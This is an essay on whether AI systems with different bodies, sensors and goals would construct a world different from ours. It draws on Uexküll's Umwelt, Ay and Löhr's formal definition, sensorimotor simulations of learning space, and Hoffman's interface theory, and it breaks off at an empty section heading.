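# Whether AI systems with different bodies and senses would build a different reality from ours

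## The claim and its terms

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt*, the German word for surroundings, to mean the part of the world that a given organism can perceive and act on. He applied the term to animals, and roboticists and AI researchers have since applied it to machines. This raises the question of whether an AI system with a different body, sensors and tasks from ours would divide up the world as people do. Some researchers expect such a system to develop its own reality. Others expect capable systems to converge because there is only one world to learn about.

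Uexküll's best-known example, from *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), is a mated female tick, which has no eyes. Her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig, where she waits until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. Then she drops. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot and bores in. Otherwise she climbs back up. She has no sense of taste and will drink any liquid at the right temperature through an artificial membrane. Uexküll asked his readers to picture a soap bubble around each creature, filled with what that creature alone perceives. He called what an animal perceives its perceptual world (*Merkwelt*) and what it does its effector world (*Wirkwelt*). Together they make up its Umwelt. In a newer translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he adds that an animal's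 Umwelt is a piece cut out of its surroundings, and that those surroundings are only the human observer's own Umwelt.

Later work has found that some ticks can sense body heat from a distance. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, put two American species in a metre-long box with a warm plate at one end. The ticks walked to the plate unless foil blocked its heat radiation or wax covered a small pit on their forelegs. Carr and Salgado estimate that a female lone star tick could detect a person's body heat from up to four metres away. An earlier experiment had missed this sense because its heat source gave off hardly any radiation. A description of another creature's Umwelt is therefore a hypothesis, and it can easily leave out one of the creature's senses.

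*Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics* (Soma and Herstad, 2018) describes a robot lawnmower called Roberto that roams a garden at random. Soma and Herstad count five cues that it responds to: a boundary wire, collisions, its battery level, the time, and a guide wire to the charging station, which it ignores except when leaving or returning. A person in the same garden sees flowers, an apple tree, a table and chairs. To the mower, anything solid enough to trigger the collision sensor is just an obstacle, which it can't detect until it hits it. Apples that fall on the lawn in late summer don't trigger the sensor, so the mower drives over them, its knives jam, and someone has to free it.

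Uexküll would have objected to the comparison, because he saw an animal as a subject that operates its organs, not as a mere machine. Soma and Herstad agree that robots are not subjects, and they use words like "perceive" metaphorically when describing the mower. In *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, prefers to speak of a robot's Merkwelt, or what it senses, because one can list this without settling whether the robot has experiences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, if the "4E" view of the mind as embodied, embedded, enacted and extended is right, a conscious drone would experience the world differently from a conscious humanoid robot. The question of how machines divide up the world does not depend on this claim about consciousness.

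### World models, ontologies and bodies

An agent such as Roberto can have an Umwelt without keeping any picture of the world. A *world model* is the internal structure an agent uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. Researchers use the phrase loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and models of physical dynamics, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that results under one meaning may not be comparable with results under another. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives a more exact definition with three parts, which are an estimate of the hidden state of the world, an account of how that state produces observations, and an account of how it changes when the agent acts. Newer Roombas have a modest version of this. An upward-looking camera picks out features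 of the room, and the software uses them to build a map and marks the areas where the machine has spent time.

*Constructed reality* is the world as an agent's world model presents it, as distinct from the world that causes the agent's observations. People have one too. In an illusion by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, viewers see red strawberries, but Brooks examined the image's 734,449 pixels and found that only 122 contain more red than green and blue, by at most 6 steps on a scale of 255. The pixels look grey in isolation. Because the visual system allows for odd lighting, viewers correctly see the strawberries as red but misjudge the color of the pixels. *Engineering Sentience* (2025) calls this sort of representation a "Reality Model", which can differ from the raw sensory data and may itself be false.

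An *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and categories that a world model uses. Chairs and tables belong to the human one. An ontology doesn't have to contain separate objects. For example, the sonar robot in *BatSLAM* (Steckel and Peremans, 2013) mapped ordinary offices without interpreting its echoes as individual things or landmarks.

*Embodiment* covers the sensors, the actuators and the physical or digital situation through which an agent receives input and acts. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, excluding agents that exist only on the web and have no visual form. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats embodiment as a matter of degree that depends on how much the state of the environment can change the agent's own sensors, decision rule and actuators. By that measure, a simulated learner has a little embodiment,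 and a living animal has the most, because the world can injure or reshape any part of it. The wider sense suits this question because a program that reads web pages also receives some inputs and not others. An AI's body could then be any of the following.

| Body | What comes in | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | Text, most of it by people | Produce more text |
| Software agent | Web pages, files, error messages | Click, type, run code, send messages |
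| One robot | Images, sounds, touch and joint positions, from one place at a time | Move itself and nearby things |
| Fleet of robots sharing one model | The same, from many places at once | Act in many places at once |
| Network of scientific instruments | Readings such as radio waves or ground tremors, over a wide area | Aim and schedule the instruments, and perhaps nothing else |

Only the single robot is much like an animal, with one location and one point of view.

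### The argument and the reply to it

With these terms the argument for a separate machine reality runs as follows.

1. An agent's sensors and actions limit which states of the world it can tell apart.
2. Its goals, and the costs of sensing and computing, select which of those distinctions it keeps.
3. Advanced AI will differ from people both in sensors and actions and in goals and costs.
4. So the constructed reality of advanced AI will differ from ours.

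The weak reading of the conclusion is close to trivial, since a colour-blind person and a person with full colour vision already differ in this way. The strong reading, that an AI will deal with objects people cannot understand, does not follow from the premises alone. The premises concern inputs and pressures, and very different inputs can yield the same distinction. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues for difference but accepts that echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all reveal a solid obstacle.

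The premise that advanced AI will differ from people is also a forecast about what engineers will build. Brooks makes that forecast plausible for home robots. Their builders will use phone components because they are cheap, and the robots will then pick up Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals. But engineers may just as well build a humanoid with two cameras and train it on films of people at work.

One objection to the argument is that the apples still stopped the knives, though they had no place in Roberto's Umwelt. The same world causes every agent's observations, and an agent that has to cope with a process must somehow match the way that process runs. *Business World Model* (2026) recounts a precise version of this idea from control theory. Francis and Wonham stated in 1976 that a regulator's feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics of the disturbances and target signals the regulator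 handles. Two regulators that face the same disturbance would then have to contain the same dynamics, even if their sensors differ.

It is less clear how much this settles, because a single cause of everyone's observations does not by itself determine a single model. The principle covers only the signals the regulator must handle, and many models may fit beyond them. *AI in a vat* (2025) considers a designer who wants to simulate the world for a simple robot. A simulation that went down to quantum effects and included regions the robot can never reach would be far larger than necessary, and the robot could not tell a whole class of world models apart from its position.

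People can also extend their senses with instruments. Uexküll counted telescopes, microphones and radio sets as "perception tools". Brooks reports that Dina Katabi and her students at MIT detect breathing and heart rate from the way a body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. People can't feel these disturbances, but they can read the measurements on a screen. An instrument has much less effect, though, on how people sort its readings or whether they bother to look at them.

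Today's AI learns from human records. Bosch and colleagues point out that vision models train on photographs that people took of human environments, and often learn categories that people named. They therefore advise caution about the similarities researchers have found between networks and brains, which may reflect a narrow sample of systems. Training on human records is a fair reason to expect present systems to share much of our ontology, but that reason doesn't apply to systems that learn mainly from something else.

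### Three kinds of divergence

"Different reality" can mean several things, and one can occur without the others. Two agents have a *difference in access* when one can tell apart states of the world that the other cannot. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on a flower that people miss, but it cannot see red. Brooks's home robot might recognise who is approaching behind it from a Bluetooth signature.

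Two agents show a *difference in organisation* when they hold much the same information but group and relate it differently. *A fully autonomous terrestrial bat-like acoustic robot* (Eliakim, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes a sonar-guided machine, the "Robat", that travelled through two greenhouses in Tel Aviv University's botanical garden. It had one loudspeaker and two microphones. It mapped obstacles from their echoes, and a neural network sorted them into plants and non-plants. The network reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing would give 50%. It classified 77% of the plants correctly but only 58% of the other objects, because a fence or a bamboo mesh returns an echo much like that of foliage. Eliakim and colleagues suspect that the choice of categories caused the errors, and conjecture that bats may instead sort objects into those that scatter sound diffusely and those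 that return a sharp glint. The same recordings allow either sorting, and a fence, which the first separates from plants, could be grouped with them in the second.

Two agents have a *difference in priority* when they could make the same distinctions but keep different ones because their goals differ. *A robotic model of efficient prey finding in the gleaning bat* describes a robot arm with a sonar head that faces several artificial leaves, one of which carries a printed insect. Its task is to approach that leaf and disregard the empty ones. The same sonar could presumably help a robot with a different goal compare the empty leaves by size or tilt.

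Distinguishing between differences in access, organisation and priorities matters because they have different remedies. An instrument, or a report from the agent that has the sensor, can close a gap in access. A gap in organisation calls for a translation between two sets of categories. Neither remedy helps much with different priorities unless the goals change. Real systems mix the three kinds of difference. The Robat, for example, sorts echoes in its own way and also lacks colour vision.

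None of these differences by itself means that two agents hold contradictory beliefs. Beliefs contradict each other only if they cannot all be true, and "this is a fence" and "this scatters sound diffusely" can both be true of one object. Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, works through a neat case. An object moves at constant speed toward a hand-off point. Agent A represents the coming hand-off by the distance left, *d*, and the speed, *v*. Agent B represents it by the time left, *τ*. They observe at different moments, *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub>, but each can work out a clock time for the event:

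- Agent A: *t*<sub>A</sub> + *d*/*v*
- Agent B: *t*<sub>B</sub> + *τ*

Suppose that at noon A estimates a distance of 6 metres and a speed of 2 metres per second, and one second later B estimates that 2 seconds remain. Both then expect the hand-off at three seconds past noon. Nobody can recover the distance from the time alone, but that loss doesn't matter for this task.

Agreement does not guarantee truth either. If A and B can compare only the gap between their clock times, they cannot detect an error they share. Such an error does no harm if they only need to act in step with each other, but if they need to meet the object, they can agree perfectly and both miss it.

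A real contradiction requires a further assumption, typically that whatever one fails to detect is not there. Roberto's control program in effect uses this assumption, since it treats the lawn as clear and keeps mowing unless there is a collision. The person who can see the apples would say that the lawn is not clear.

### Copies of the world or maps for action

Two agents may have different models and both be right. Bosch and colleagues set out two philosophical positions on whether this is normal or a sign that one agent has more to learn. A *realist* about world models holds that the world has one structure, independent of any observer, and that a good model copies it. On this view, differences between capable systems are mostly shortfalls that more data and capacity should reduce. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim by Huh and colleagues (2024) that capable networks converge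 on one shared statistical model of reality, is a realist idea.

A *pragmatist* sees a world model as a map for action and judges it by how useful it is. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is but doesn't need to simulate every particle. Two models can therefore both be good enough for their users and still remain different forever, because the users do different things. Bosch and colleagues lean this way, at least for the study of brains. Their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis is that systems' representations align only as far as the constraints on those systems overlap. Engineers often talk like pragmatists too. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls for a model of the possibilities an agent can act on, and *Agentic World Modeling* measures a model by the decisions it makes possible.

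Realists and pragmatists can both accept that there is a common world. Uexküll called the belief in "one and only one world" an illusion, but a pragmatist need not agree. A lawnmower can work with a map that doesn't distinguish chairs from tables, but apples missing from the map will still stop its blades. Realists and pragmatists disagree about an AI that predicts well, acts effectively and uses categories that match none of ours. The realist will ask which side has the structure of the world wrong, while the pragmatist will first ask what each set of categories is for.

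## How sensors and actions limit what an agent can tell apart

The argument for a separate machine reality starts from the premise that an agent's sensors and actions limit which states of the world it can tell apart. Uexküll supported this premise with examples from individual animal species. In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2015) gave it a precise mathematical form that applies to any agent with sensors and actuators. Their definition also shows that a difference in sensors may have little effect on what an agent can tell apart once it can act.

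### A definition of Umwelt

Ay and Löhr begin with a loop between an agent and the world. The agent's sensors take a reading, possibly noisy, of the world's current state. The agent updates its memory with the reading and chooses an action. That action and the world's current state together determine the next state, or the probabilities of several next states. Uexküll had already described the same loop for animals and called it the function-circle.

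If an agent cannot tell two states of the world apart, whatever it senses or does, they are one state for the agent, even if an outside observer can tell them apart. Grouping these states together sorts the world into classes, which are the states of the agent's own world. A *distinction* here is any set of world states for which knowing the class is enough to decide whether the world is in the set. An agent with only the classes "left" and "right" can make the distinctions "left" and "right", plus two trivial ones, "either" and "neither". In general, *n* classes give 2<sup>*n*</sup> distinctions, because each class can be in the set or out of it. The opposite of a distinction is also a distinction, as is any combination of distinctions by "and" or "or". Mathematicians call a collection that is closed in this way a σ-algebra, and Ay and Löhr define an agent's Umwelt as one.

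The distinctions grow in steps. Let β(*w*) stand for the probabilities of the various sensor readings when the world is in state *w*. Let α<sub>*a*</sub>(*w*; *B*) stand for the probability that the world ends up in the set *B* if the agent takes action *a* in state *w*. Then:

- *D*<sub>0</sub> = σ(β)
- *D*<sub>*n*</sub> = σ(α<sub>*a*</sub>(·; *B*), for every action *a* and every *B* in *D*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

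Here σ(…) means every distinction one could make by knowing the quantities in the brackets. The agent begins with whatever its sensors register at once. At the next step, it can also tell two states apart if some action is more likely to lead from one than from the other into a set it could already recognise. Later steps add distinctions that take two actions, then three, and so on, and the complete collection combines the distinctions from all the steps. Ay and Löhr link *D*<sub>0</sub> to Uexküll's simple Merkwelt, and the later additions to what he called its higher grades.

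### Eight states on a table

In a simple example, an object on a table is on the left or the right, red or green, and heavy or light, which makes eight states. An agent can push the object or wait. Pushing moves the object to the other side if it is light and does nothing if it is heavy, and waiting changes nothing.

Agent A senses position and colour. Its sensors alone give it four classes (left-red, left-green, right-red and right-green), and each contains one heavy and one light state. Suppose A pushes a red object that is on the left. If the object ends up on the right, it was light, and if it stays put, it was heavy. The same test splits each of the other classes, so A can tell all eight states apart. A can't sense weight or effort directly, but it can tell heavy objects from light ones by whether they move when pushed.

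Agent B senses only position, so it starts with two classes of four states each, left and right. Pushing splits these into left-heavy, left-light, right-heavy and right-light. A second push splits them no further, because B can already predict that a light object will move back and a heavy one will stay where it is. Red and green objects respond identically to everything B can do, so no sequence of pushes will separate them.

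Then somebody gives B a device that moves the object to the other side only when the object is red. B can sense position, so it can now use the device to tell whether the object is red. Each of B's four classes splits in two, which gives B the same eight classes as A.

| Agent | Senses | Classes from sensing alone | With the push | With the push and the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Position and colour | 4 | 8 | 8 |
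| B | Position | 2 | 4 | 8 |

B has closed a gap in access without gaining a colour sensor. The recursion shows that an agent gains access to a property if some action makes that property affect something the agent can already sense. The action may involve a long chain of devices, as in Katabi's Wi-Fi measurements of heart rate. Many physical properties can be made to move a pointer, so a gap in access between people and machines need not be permanent. A property would stay hidden permanently only if no action or device could make it affect anything the agent senses.

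Access through an instrument still differs from access through a sense. A sees an object's colour at a glance, while B has to act to find it out and can learn that an object is red only by moving it. Using the device again brings the object back, but many real tests are not reversible. If objects in this world stuck to the table after one push or one use of the device, B could find out an object's weight or its colour, but never both. Ay and Löhr's definition would still give B all eight classes, because it requires only that for any two states some sequence of actions would separate them, not that a single sequence would separate them all.

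Acting isn't always necessary either. If wind occasionally blew light objects across the table, B could learn their weight by waiting. Ay and Löhr therefore allow that a *passive observer*, which senses but cannot act, may have an Umwelt richer than its immediate readings. A *blind actor*, which acts but senses nothing, has no Umwelt, because only someone else can tell the effects of its actions apart. In this account, an Umwelt requires sensing, and action can extend it. This is weaker than the claim that only an agent with a body that acts can know a world. A system that only watches can know a good deal, but it depends on its surroundings to produce the changes it learns from.

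The definition also lets us compare two agents. With pushing alone, each of B's four classes combines two of A's, so A can make every distinction that B can, and B's world is a coarser version of A's. Two agents can also each make distinctions that the other misses, as when one senses only weight and the other only colour. Ay and Löhr add that two agents' Umwelten will generally differ even in a shared environment, because each agent's surroundings include the other agent, with its sensors and memory. The distinctions the agents have in common, they say, must concern the world they share. They also suggest matching distinctions that coincide with probability one. If every red object on the table happened to be heavy and every green one light, one agent's "red" and another's "heavy" would pick out the same objects until someone added a red object that was light in weight.

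### Worlds with nothing missing

Before B had the device, its four classes accounted for everything it could detect. Position, weight and B's own actions determined every reading it could take, so no prediction failed in a way that hinted at colour, and B had no reason to look for a device that would reveal it.

Ay and Löhr prove a version of this for less tidy worlds. They first point out that the recursion uses the true mechanism α by which the world changes, which the agent may not know. Imagine an agent that can only watch a lamp. Usually the lamp is on or off at random, like a series of fair coin tosses. But the world can also start in a special state from which it moves, with even odds, into a state where the lamp is certainly on or one where it is certainly off, before the random flicker begins. The recursion, like anyone who knows the mechanism, separates the special start from ordinary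 flicker. The agent cannot tell them apart however long it watches, because it sees the equivalent of a fair coin toss each time in either case.

For this reason Ay and Löhr define the Umwelt by a stricter test. Two states belong to the same class if they would produce the same probabilities of sensor readings under every possible sequence of actions. This test never yields more distinctions than the recursion and sometimes yields fewer. The two methods agree in the eight-state example because nothing in it is random, so if two states look alike under every sequence of actions, the states that follow them must also look alike.

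They then show that, under technical conditions which every finite world meets, there is always a substitute mechanism that involves only the agent's own distinctions and produces exactly the same readings as the real one. An agent that used the substitute as its world model would have a perfect model of its possible observations, but it could still be wrong about anything those observations don't settle. In the lamp example, it could treat the special start as plain flicker without its predictions getting any worse.

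This matters to the dispute between realists and pragmatists because two agents can both predict all of their own observations perfectly while using different categories, and either set of categories may be incomplete. Realists can reply that this result only covers a fixed set of sensors and actions. Once B has the device, its old model fails, because some of the objects it regarded as identical now move and others do not. A realist would therefore expect models to converge as agents gain more ways to probe the world. That is plausible, but convergence would then depend on which instruments agents actually acquire, and an agent that predicts its present observations perfectly has no prediction errors to prompt it to acquire another.

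### Learning about space through an unknown body

Instruments let agents detect properties that their own sensors miss, but only one property at a time. If agents with no sensors in common could each work out the same large-scale structure on their own, that would be stronger evidence that they share a world. Researchers have studied this mainly for the structure of space.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed in the 1890s that people learn about space from changes they can undo. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) explains his idea in terms of an agent that knows nothing about its body or the world but can still notice that it can cancel some changes in its sensations by moving. If a cup slides to the left, you can get the old view back by shifting your head the same amount, but no movement will restore the view if the cup changes colour. An outside observer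 would describe the cancellable changes as changes of place, but the agent can notice them without a concept of place and without knowing what its sensors measure.

*Is There Something Out There?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) turned this idea into a procedure that the brain of a simulated organism could use to deduce the number of dimensions of the space around it, even if its sensory inputs and motor outputs were wired arbitrarily. A companion paper by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, applies the procedure to the head of a virtual rat with 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, two ears and eight whiskers. A random matrix scrambled these 90 signals into 300 numbers, which were the only input the algorithm received. The algorithm also output 300 numbers, and another random matrix turned them into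 16 settings for the position and direction of the head, the directions of the eyes, the pupils and the eyelids. The rat's surroundings consisted of nine small lights.

The algorithm counted independent ways in which its 300 inputs could change. With the lights still and the head moving, there were 14, two fewer than the number of settings, because a pupil and its eyelids both just let in more or less light. With the head still and the lights moving there were 27, three for each light. If these two groups of changes had nothing in common, the total would have been 41. The algorithm found only 35, so the overlap was

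14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

A rigid body can move in six ways in three-dimensional space, three by shifting and three by turning. In a space of *n* dimensions the number is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so a rat in a flat world would have found three. The overlap contains the changes that the rat and its surroundings can each produce, which are the ones Poincaré had in mind. It excludes the change produced by turning one eye, because no movement of the lights would change the view in that eye and nothing else. The algorithm could also use the overlap to work out motor commands that moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands had moved the head, eyes and lids without coordination.

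The result does not depend on the scrambling. Philipona and colleagues prove that the changes that leave sensory input unchanged are the same for every code that carries the same information. They give the example of a light sensor of unknown type near a single lamp. Its readings depend on its design, but any such sensor will give equal readings at equal distances from the lamp. This is probably the best argument in this literature that agents with different bodies can share a world, but it requires that the sensors, from a fixed posture, register every change in the surroundings as a different input. The programmers also helped the simulated rat by keeping the lights still while the head moved and the head still while the lights moved. A real animal would have to work out for itself when its surroundings were at rest. The count of six also doesn't separate shifts from turns, a problem the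 researchers left to later work.

### How far the agreement extends

In *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2015), Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues simulate a simpler body and recover more of the structure of space. The body is an arm with three segments and four motors that moves in a plane and carries a retina of six cells. The cells' readings depend on the lights nearby, so they can't by themselves yield a notion of space that stays the same from one room to the next. But the arm has one more motor than it needs, so many combinations of joint angles put the retina in the same place facing the same way. In any given room, these combinations all give the same readings. The program sampled 2,500 arm positions, found the set of equivalent motor commands for each, and measured how far apart the sets were. Together the sets formed the mathematical product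 of a plane and a circle, where the plane corresponds to the retina's position and the circle to its orientation.

*Discovering space* uses the same arm and adds Poincaré's test. An object made of ten lights moved among about 4,000 positions, and after each move the program searched for an arm posture that would restore the old reading. It found one for 648 positions, and most of the rest were out of reach. When the program occasionally rearranged the lights at random instead, no posture restored the reading. The compensating postures formed a two-dimensional surface with the right neighbours but the wrong distances, so it curled up like a tube. Laflaquière and colleagues corrected the distances by having the arm compensate for the same movement of the object from many starting postures and treating these compensations as equally long. After ten rounds of adjustment the surface was flat,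 and a straight route on this internal map moved the retina in a straight line rather than along a curve, as it had before the correction.

In the second simulation, the arm did not learn orientation as part of space. The object could shift but never turn, so turning the retina never compensated for any movement of the object, and the arm treated it like a change of colour. The researchers restricted the object this way to keep the results easy to draw. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2013) describes the same effect when the agent's movement is limited instead of the object's. Its simulated agent has a retina that can slide but not rotate, and the agent counts position as spatial but not orientation.

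In this second case, the agent still has the information. If the scene around it turns, its light readings change, so it can tell the two scenes apart, but it groups the difference with differences of shape and colour. A limit on action can therefore change how an agent organises what it senses while leaving the information it can access much the same. A body can also produce categories that people would find too broad. Laflaquière and colleagues consider an agent that controls the sensitivity of its own sensors, in surroundings where the overall brightness changes. It could cancel a brightening by turning its sensitivity down, just as it cancels a movement by moving, so it would count brightness as an extra dimension of space. They call such a map incorrect from an outside view but useful to the agent, which can deal with brightness as it deals with distance.

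They also admit that an agent's sensors could be "so simple or exotic" that they fail to capture the information needed to discover space. A lawnmower's collision sensor, which is either on or off, may be one example. But Ay and Löhr's recursion suggests that such sensors may sometimes be enough. Philipona's condition and Laflaquière's simulations concern single readings, whereas an agent with a memory can combine readings taken as it moves, much as A finds an object's weight with sensors that don't register weight. A mower that recorded when it bumped into things, and what it did in between, might work out a fair amount of a garden's layout. However, a series of readings can't help if no action brings the missing information to the sensors.

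The environment also limits what an agent can learn. If every room an agent visited had the same symmetry, so that two positions always gave the same readings, the agent would treat them as one place. Laflaquière and colleagues note that this altered space would work perfectly well for the agent as long as it stayed in such rooms. Terekhov and O'Regan cite an experiment in which kittens raised among stripes of one orientation later failed to notice the movement of objects aligned the other way. Robots trained in a warehouse with identical aisles might have a milder version of this problem.

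It is less clear what agreement about space would tell us about reality. Terekhov and O'Regan's simplest agent has one light sensor on a muscle, and it scans the lights around it before and after they shift. After the shift, a reading it got at one muscle length occurs at another, and the agent lists these pairs of lengths. The same list describes the same shift even when the lights are arranged completely differently, so it represents the movement rather than the lights. An agent in a world of only sounds could build the same kind of list for changes in pitch. From this, Terekhov and O'Regan conclude that space might be only a construct that simplifies our sensory input, and that physical space may not exist.

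The simulations don't support the last step over the ordinary view, because the programmers assigned positions to the lights and the agent recovered the structure of those positions. But the sound example does show that two agents can share a structure without sharing its subject matter. An agent that moves through pitch and an agent that moves along a line could agree on every statement about distances and how displacements add up, even though one would be describing pitch and the other location.

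### From possible distinctions to actual categories

Ay and Löhr's definition sets a limit on what an agent can distinguish, but it does not predict what a real learner will represent. Even in the eight-state example, the two can differ widely. The eight classes can be grouped to make 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, distinctions, and the definition treats them all alike. One of these groups contains the objects that are either red and light or green and heavy. To A, this is an odd mixture of colour and weight. To B, it contains the objects that respond in the same way to both its push and its device, either moving both times or staying put both times. B might well find that a natural category and use it regularly. A and B now have equal access, so their Umwelten are identical under the definition. But A detects colour from an object's surface, while B detects both colour and weight from how objects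 react to handling, so there is no reason to expect them to develop the same vocabulary.

An agent may not have a state for every distinction it can make under this definition. Ay and Löhr acknowledge this with an example of two sensors that each register one fact. Anyone who knows both readings can conclude that both facts hold, but there may be no part of the agent that draws this conclusion. For example, a building might have a smoke detector connected to one lamp and a heat detector connected to another. The building can distinguish "smoke and heat" under this definition, but none of its components responds to the combination.

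If the apples that jam the knives of Roberto the lawnmower also stop it from moving, it will no longer meet obstacles or the boundary wire, so its later sensor readings will differ from those of a mower on a clear lawn. By Ay and Löhr's test, the apples are then part of Roberto's Umwelt, even though its control program makes no use of the difference. Uexküll used the word more narrowly, for something closer to the cues an animal actually responds to.

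The definition also doesn't account for how hard a distinction is to make. If a sensor reads "on" 50% of the time in one state and 50.1% of the time in another, the two states belong to different classes. But an agent would need about a million readings to be reasonably sure which state it was in, and the world would have to stay unchanged while it took them. Real learners have to ignore some distinctions, and which ones they ignore depends on their goals and on the resources that measuring takes.

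The simulations of space also don't show that an ordinary learner would find the structure in its sensations. Laflaquière and colleagues say that, to save computing time, their program found the compensating postures using the equations of the arm and the true displacement of the object, neither of which the naive agent they describe would have. They call the methods illustrative and don't claim that an agent needs an explicit map of space. *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2018), which builds on their account, notes that other work on learning agents has mostly measured overall performance and left open where spatial knowledge comes from.

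Which kinds of learner could learn the notion of space is an open question. In 2013 Terekhov and O'Regan thought it possible to adapt statistical methods to the task. Their later paper *Learning abstract perceptual notions* (2019) treats space as out of reach of standard techniques for extracting patterns, because it is a relation between movements and sensations. This objection seems strongest against a system that receives sensory data with no record of the movements that produced them. A network that receives its own motor commands along with its camera images has the relevant data, though its training may not lead it to use them.

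The definition covers every sequence of actions an agent could take, but an agent may never try the ones that would reveal a difference. Ay and Löhr show that, for an agent without memory, a false model of the world can fit everything that happens under the agent's present habits and then fail when those habits change. If A can push but always waits, it will find only four classes, and it will be right about everything it observes. It will discover weight only if its goals give it a reason to push.

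## How goals and costs shape what an agent represents

Pushing an object to find out whether it is heavy takes time and energy, and storing the answer takes memory. An agent that is short of these can't keep every distinction it could make, so two agents with identical sensors and actions may still end up with different world models.

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, model such costs as a game. Three territories each contain a random amount of food, for example from 1 to 100. A player called Truth sees the exact amounts. A player called Simple sees a territory as green if its food exceeds a threshold and red if not, and picks a green one whenever it can. With the best threshold, about 58, their formulas give Simple an average of about 70 when it chooses first, compared with 50.5 for choosing blindly and 75.5 for choosing first with complete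 information. Seeing only two colors therefore gives Simple about three-quarters of the improvement over blind choice that complete information would give. Because seeing more takes longer and uses more energy, Mark and colleagues let Simple choose before Truth and subtract the extra energy from Truth's payoff. If these costs are high enough, Truth dies out.

Simple discards most of the information but doesn't distort what is left, since a green territory always has more food than a red one. So costs alone may only make a world model coarser. Which distinctions the model keeps depends on what the agent is for. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* says a model should capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. In artificial agents, a person often selects these properties. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) points out that in reinforcement learning, where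 a program learns from rewards, a designer typically specifies both the reward and how the program represents the state of its world. The agent then starts with an ontology someone else fitted to the task.

### Affordances and enaction

The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive *affordances*, the actions that things offer them. A knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult but not to a toddler. Affordances depend on the animal's body, yet Gibson regarded them as real features of its surroundings. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further. On their *enactive* view, an organism and its world take shape together through the organism's history of acting, so cognition does not recover a ready-made world. Colour was their main example, because colour categories depend on an animal's visual system, though the animal doesn't simply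 invent them. Neither view implies that perception is an illusion. The philosopher Anthony Chemero, who works in this tradition, denies that people or beetles represent the world exactly correctly, but he thinks there is an animal-independent world and that some of our perceptions get it right.

### The interface theory of perception

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, draws a more radical conclusion from the same starting point. His *interface theory of perception* compares what we perceive to the icons on a computer desktop. Two files in one folder may be stored in different places on the disk, and the folder is useful because it hides this. Hoffman suggests that objects, and even space and time, are icons of this kind. Hoffman and Prakash (2014) say in *Objects of consciousness* that we should take perceptions seriously but not literally. By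 this reasoning, when Samuel Johnson kicked a stone to refute the idealist Berkeley, the pain in his foot showed only that we must take stones seriously. Hoffman and Prakash accept, however, that the icons carry information about *fitness*, an organism's success at surviving and reproducing, and that fitness may count as an aspect of reality.

An agent might benefit from labels that don't preserve the order of things in the world, as in this small example modelled on one in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020). A resource comes in quantities 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose benefits to the agent are 0, 10, 10 and 0. Many real needs have this form. Prakash and colleagues mention oxygen, which sustains human life only within a narrow range of concentrations. The agent can use only two labels. If the labels keep the quantities in order, one covers {1, 2} and the other {3,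 4}. Both have an average benefit of 5, so the agent cannot use them to choose. Labels that track benefit cover {1, 4} and {2, 3}, with averages of 0 and 10. With these labels, the agent can always choose well, although it treats the smallest and largest quantities as the same thing.

The two agents differ in priority if both can register all four quantities but lack room to keep them apart, and in access if their sensors deliver only the two labels. Either way, order and payoff conflict because there are only two labels. With three labels, {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, an agent could track the payoff perfectly and keep the order too.

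Prakash and colleagues argue that such conflicts are typical. They consider every payoff function that gives at least one world state the maximum payoff, and count how many preserve order, meaning that the payoff never reverses direction from the lowest state to the highest. With four states and four payoff levels, there are 175 functions, and fewer than a quarter preserve order. With ten of each, the share is about one in 67,000 by their formula, and it approaches zero as the numbers grow. They prove similar results for three other structures, which they associate with rearranging objects, with rotating or shifting them, and with probabilities. They conclude that natural selection almost surely makes our perceptions of these structures false.

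The weak point is that jagged payoff functions, in which neighbouring quantities have unrelated payoffs, count as much as smooth ones. Prakash and colleagues reply that equal weighting is the only unbiased choice and that anyone who prefers another must justify it from the logic of natural selection. Such a justification seems available. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) point out that if similar amounts of something did not have similar payoffs, perceiving the amount would be useless. Under the jagged functions that dominate the count, an organism would therefore have no use for the sense in question. Smooth functions don't always preserve order, since the payoff for oxygen is smooth but still rises and falls. But a probability near zero, taken over all conceivable functions, is weak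 evidence about real organisms.

### What "fitness beats truth" proves

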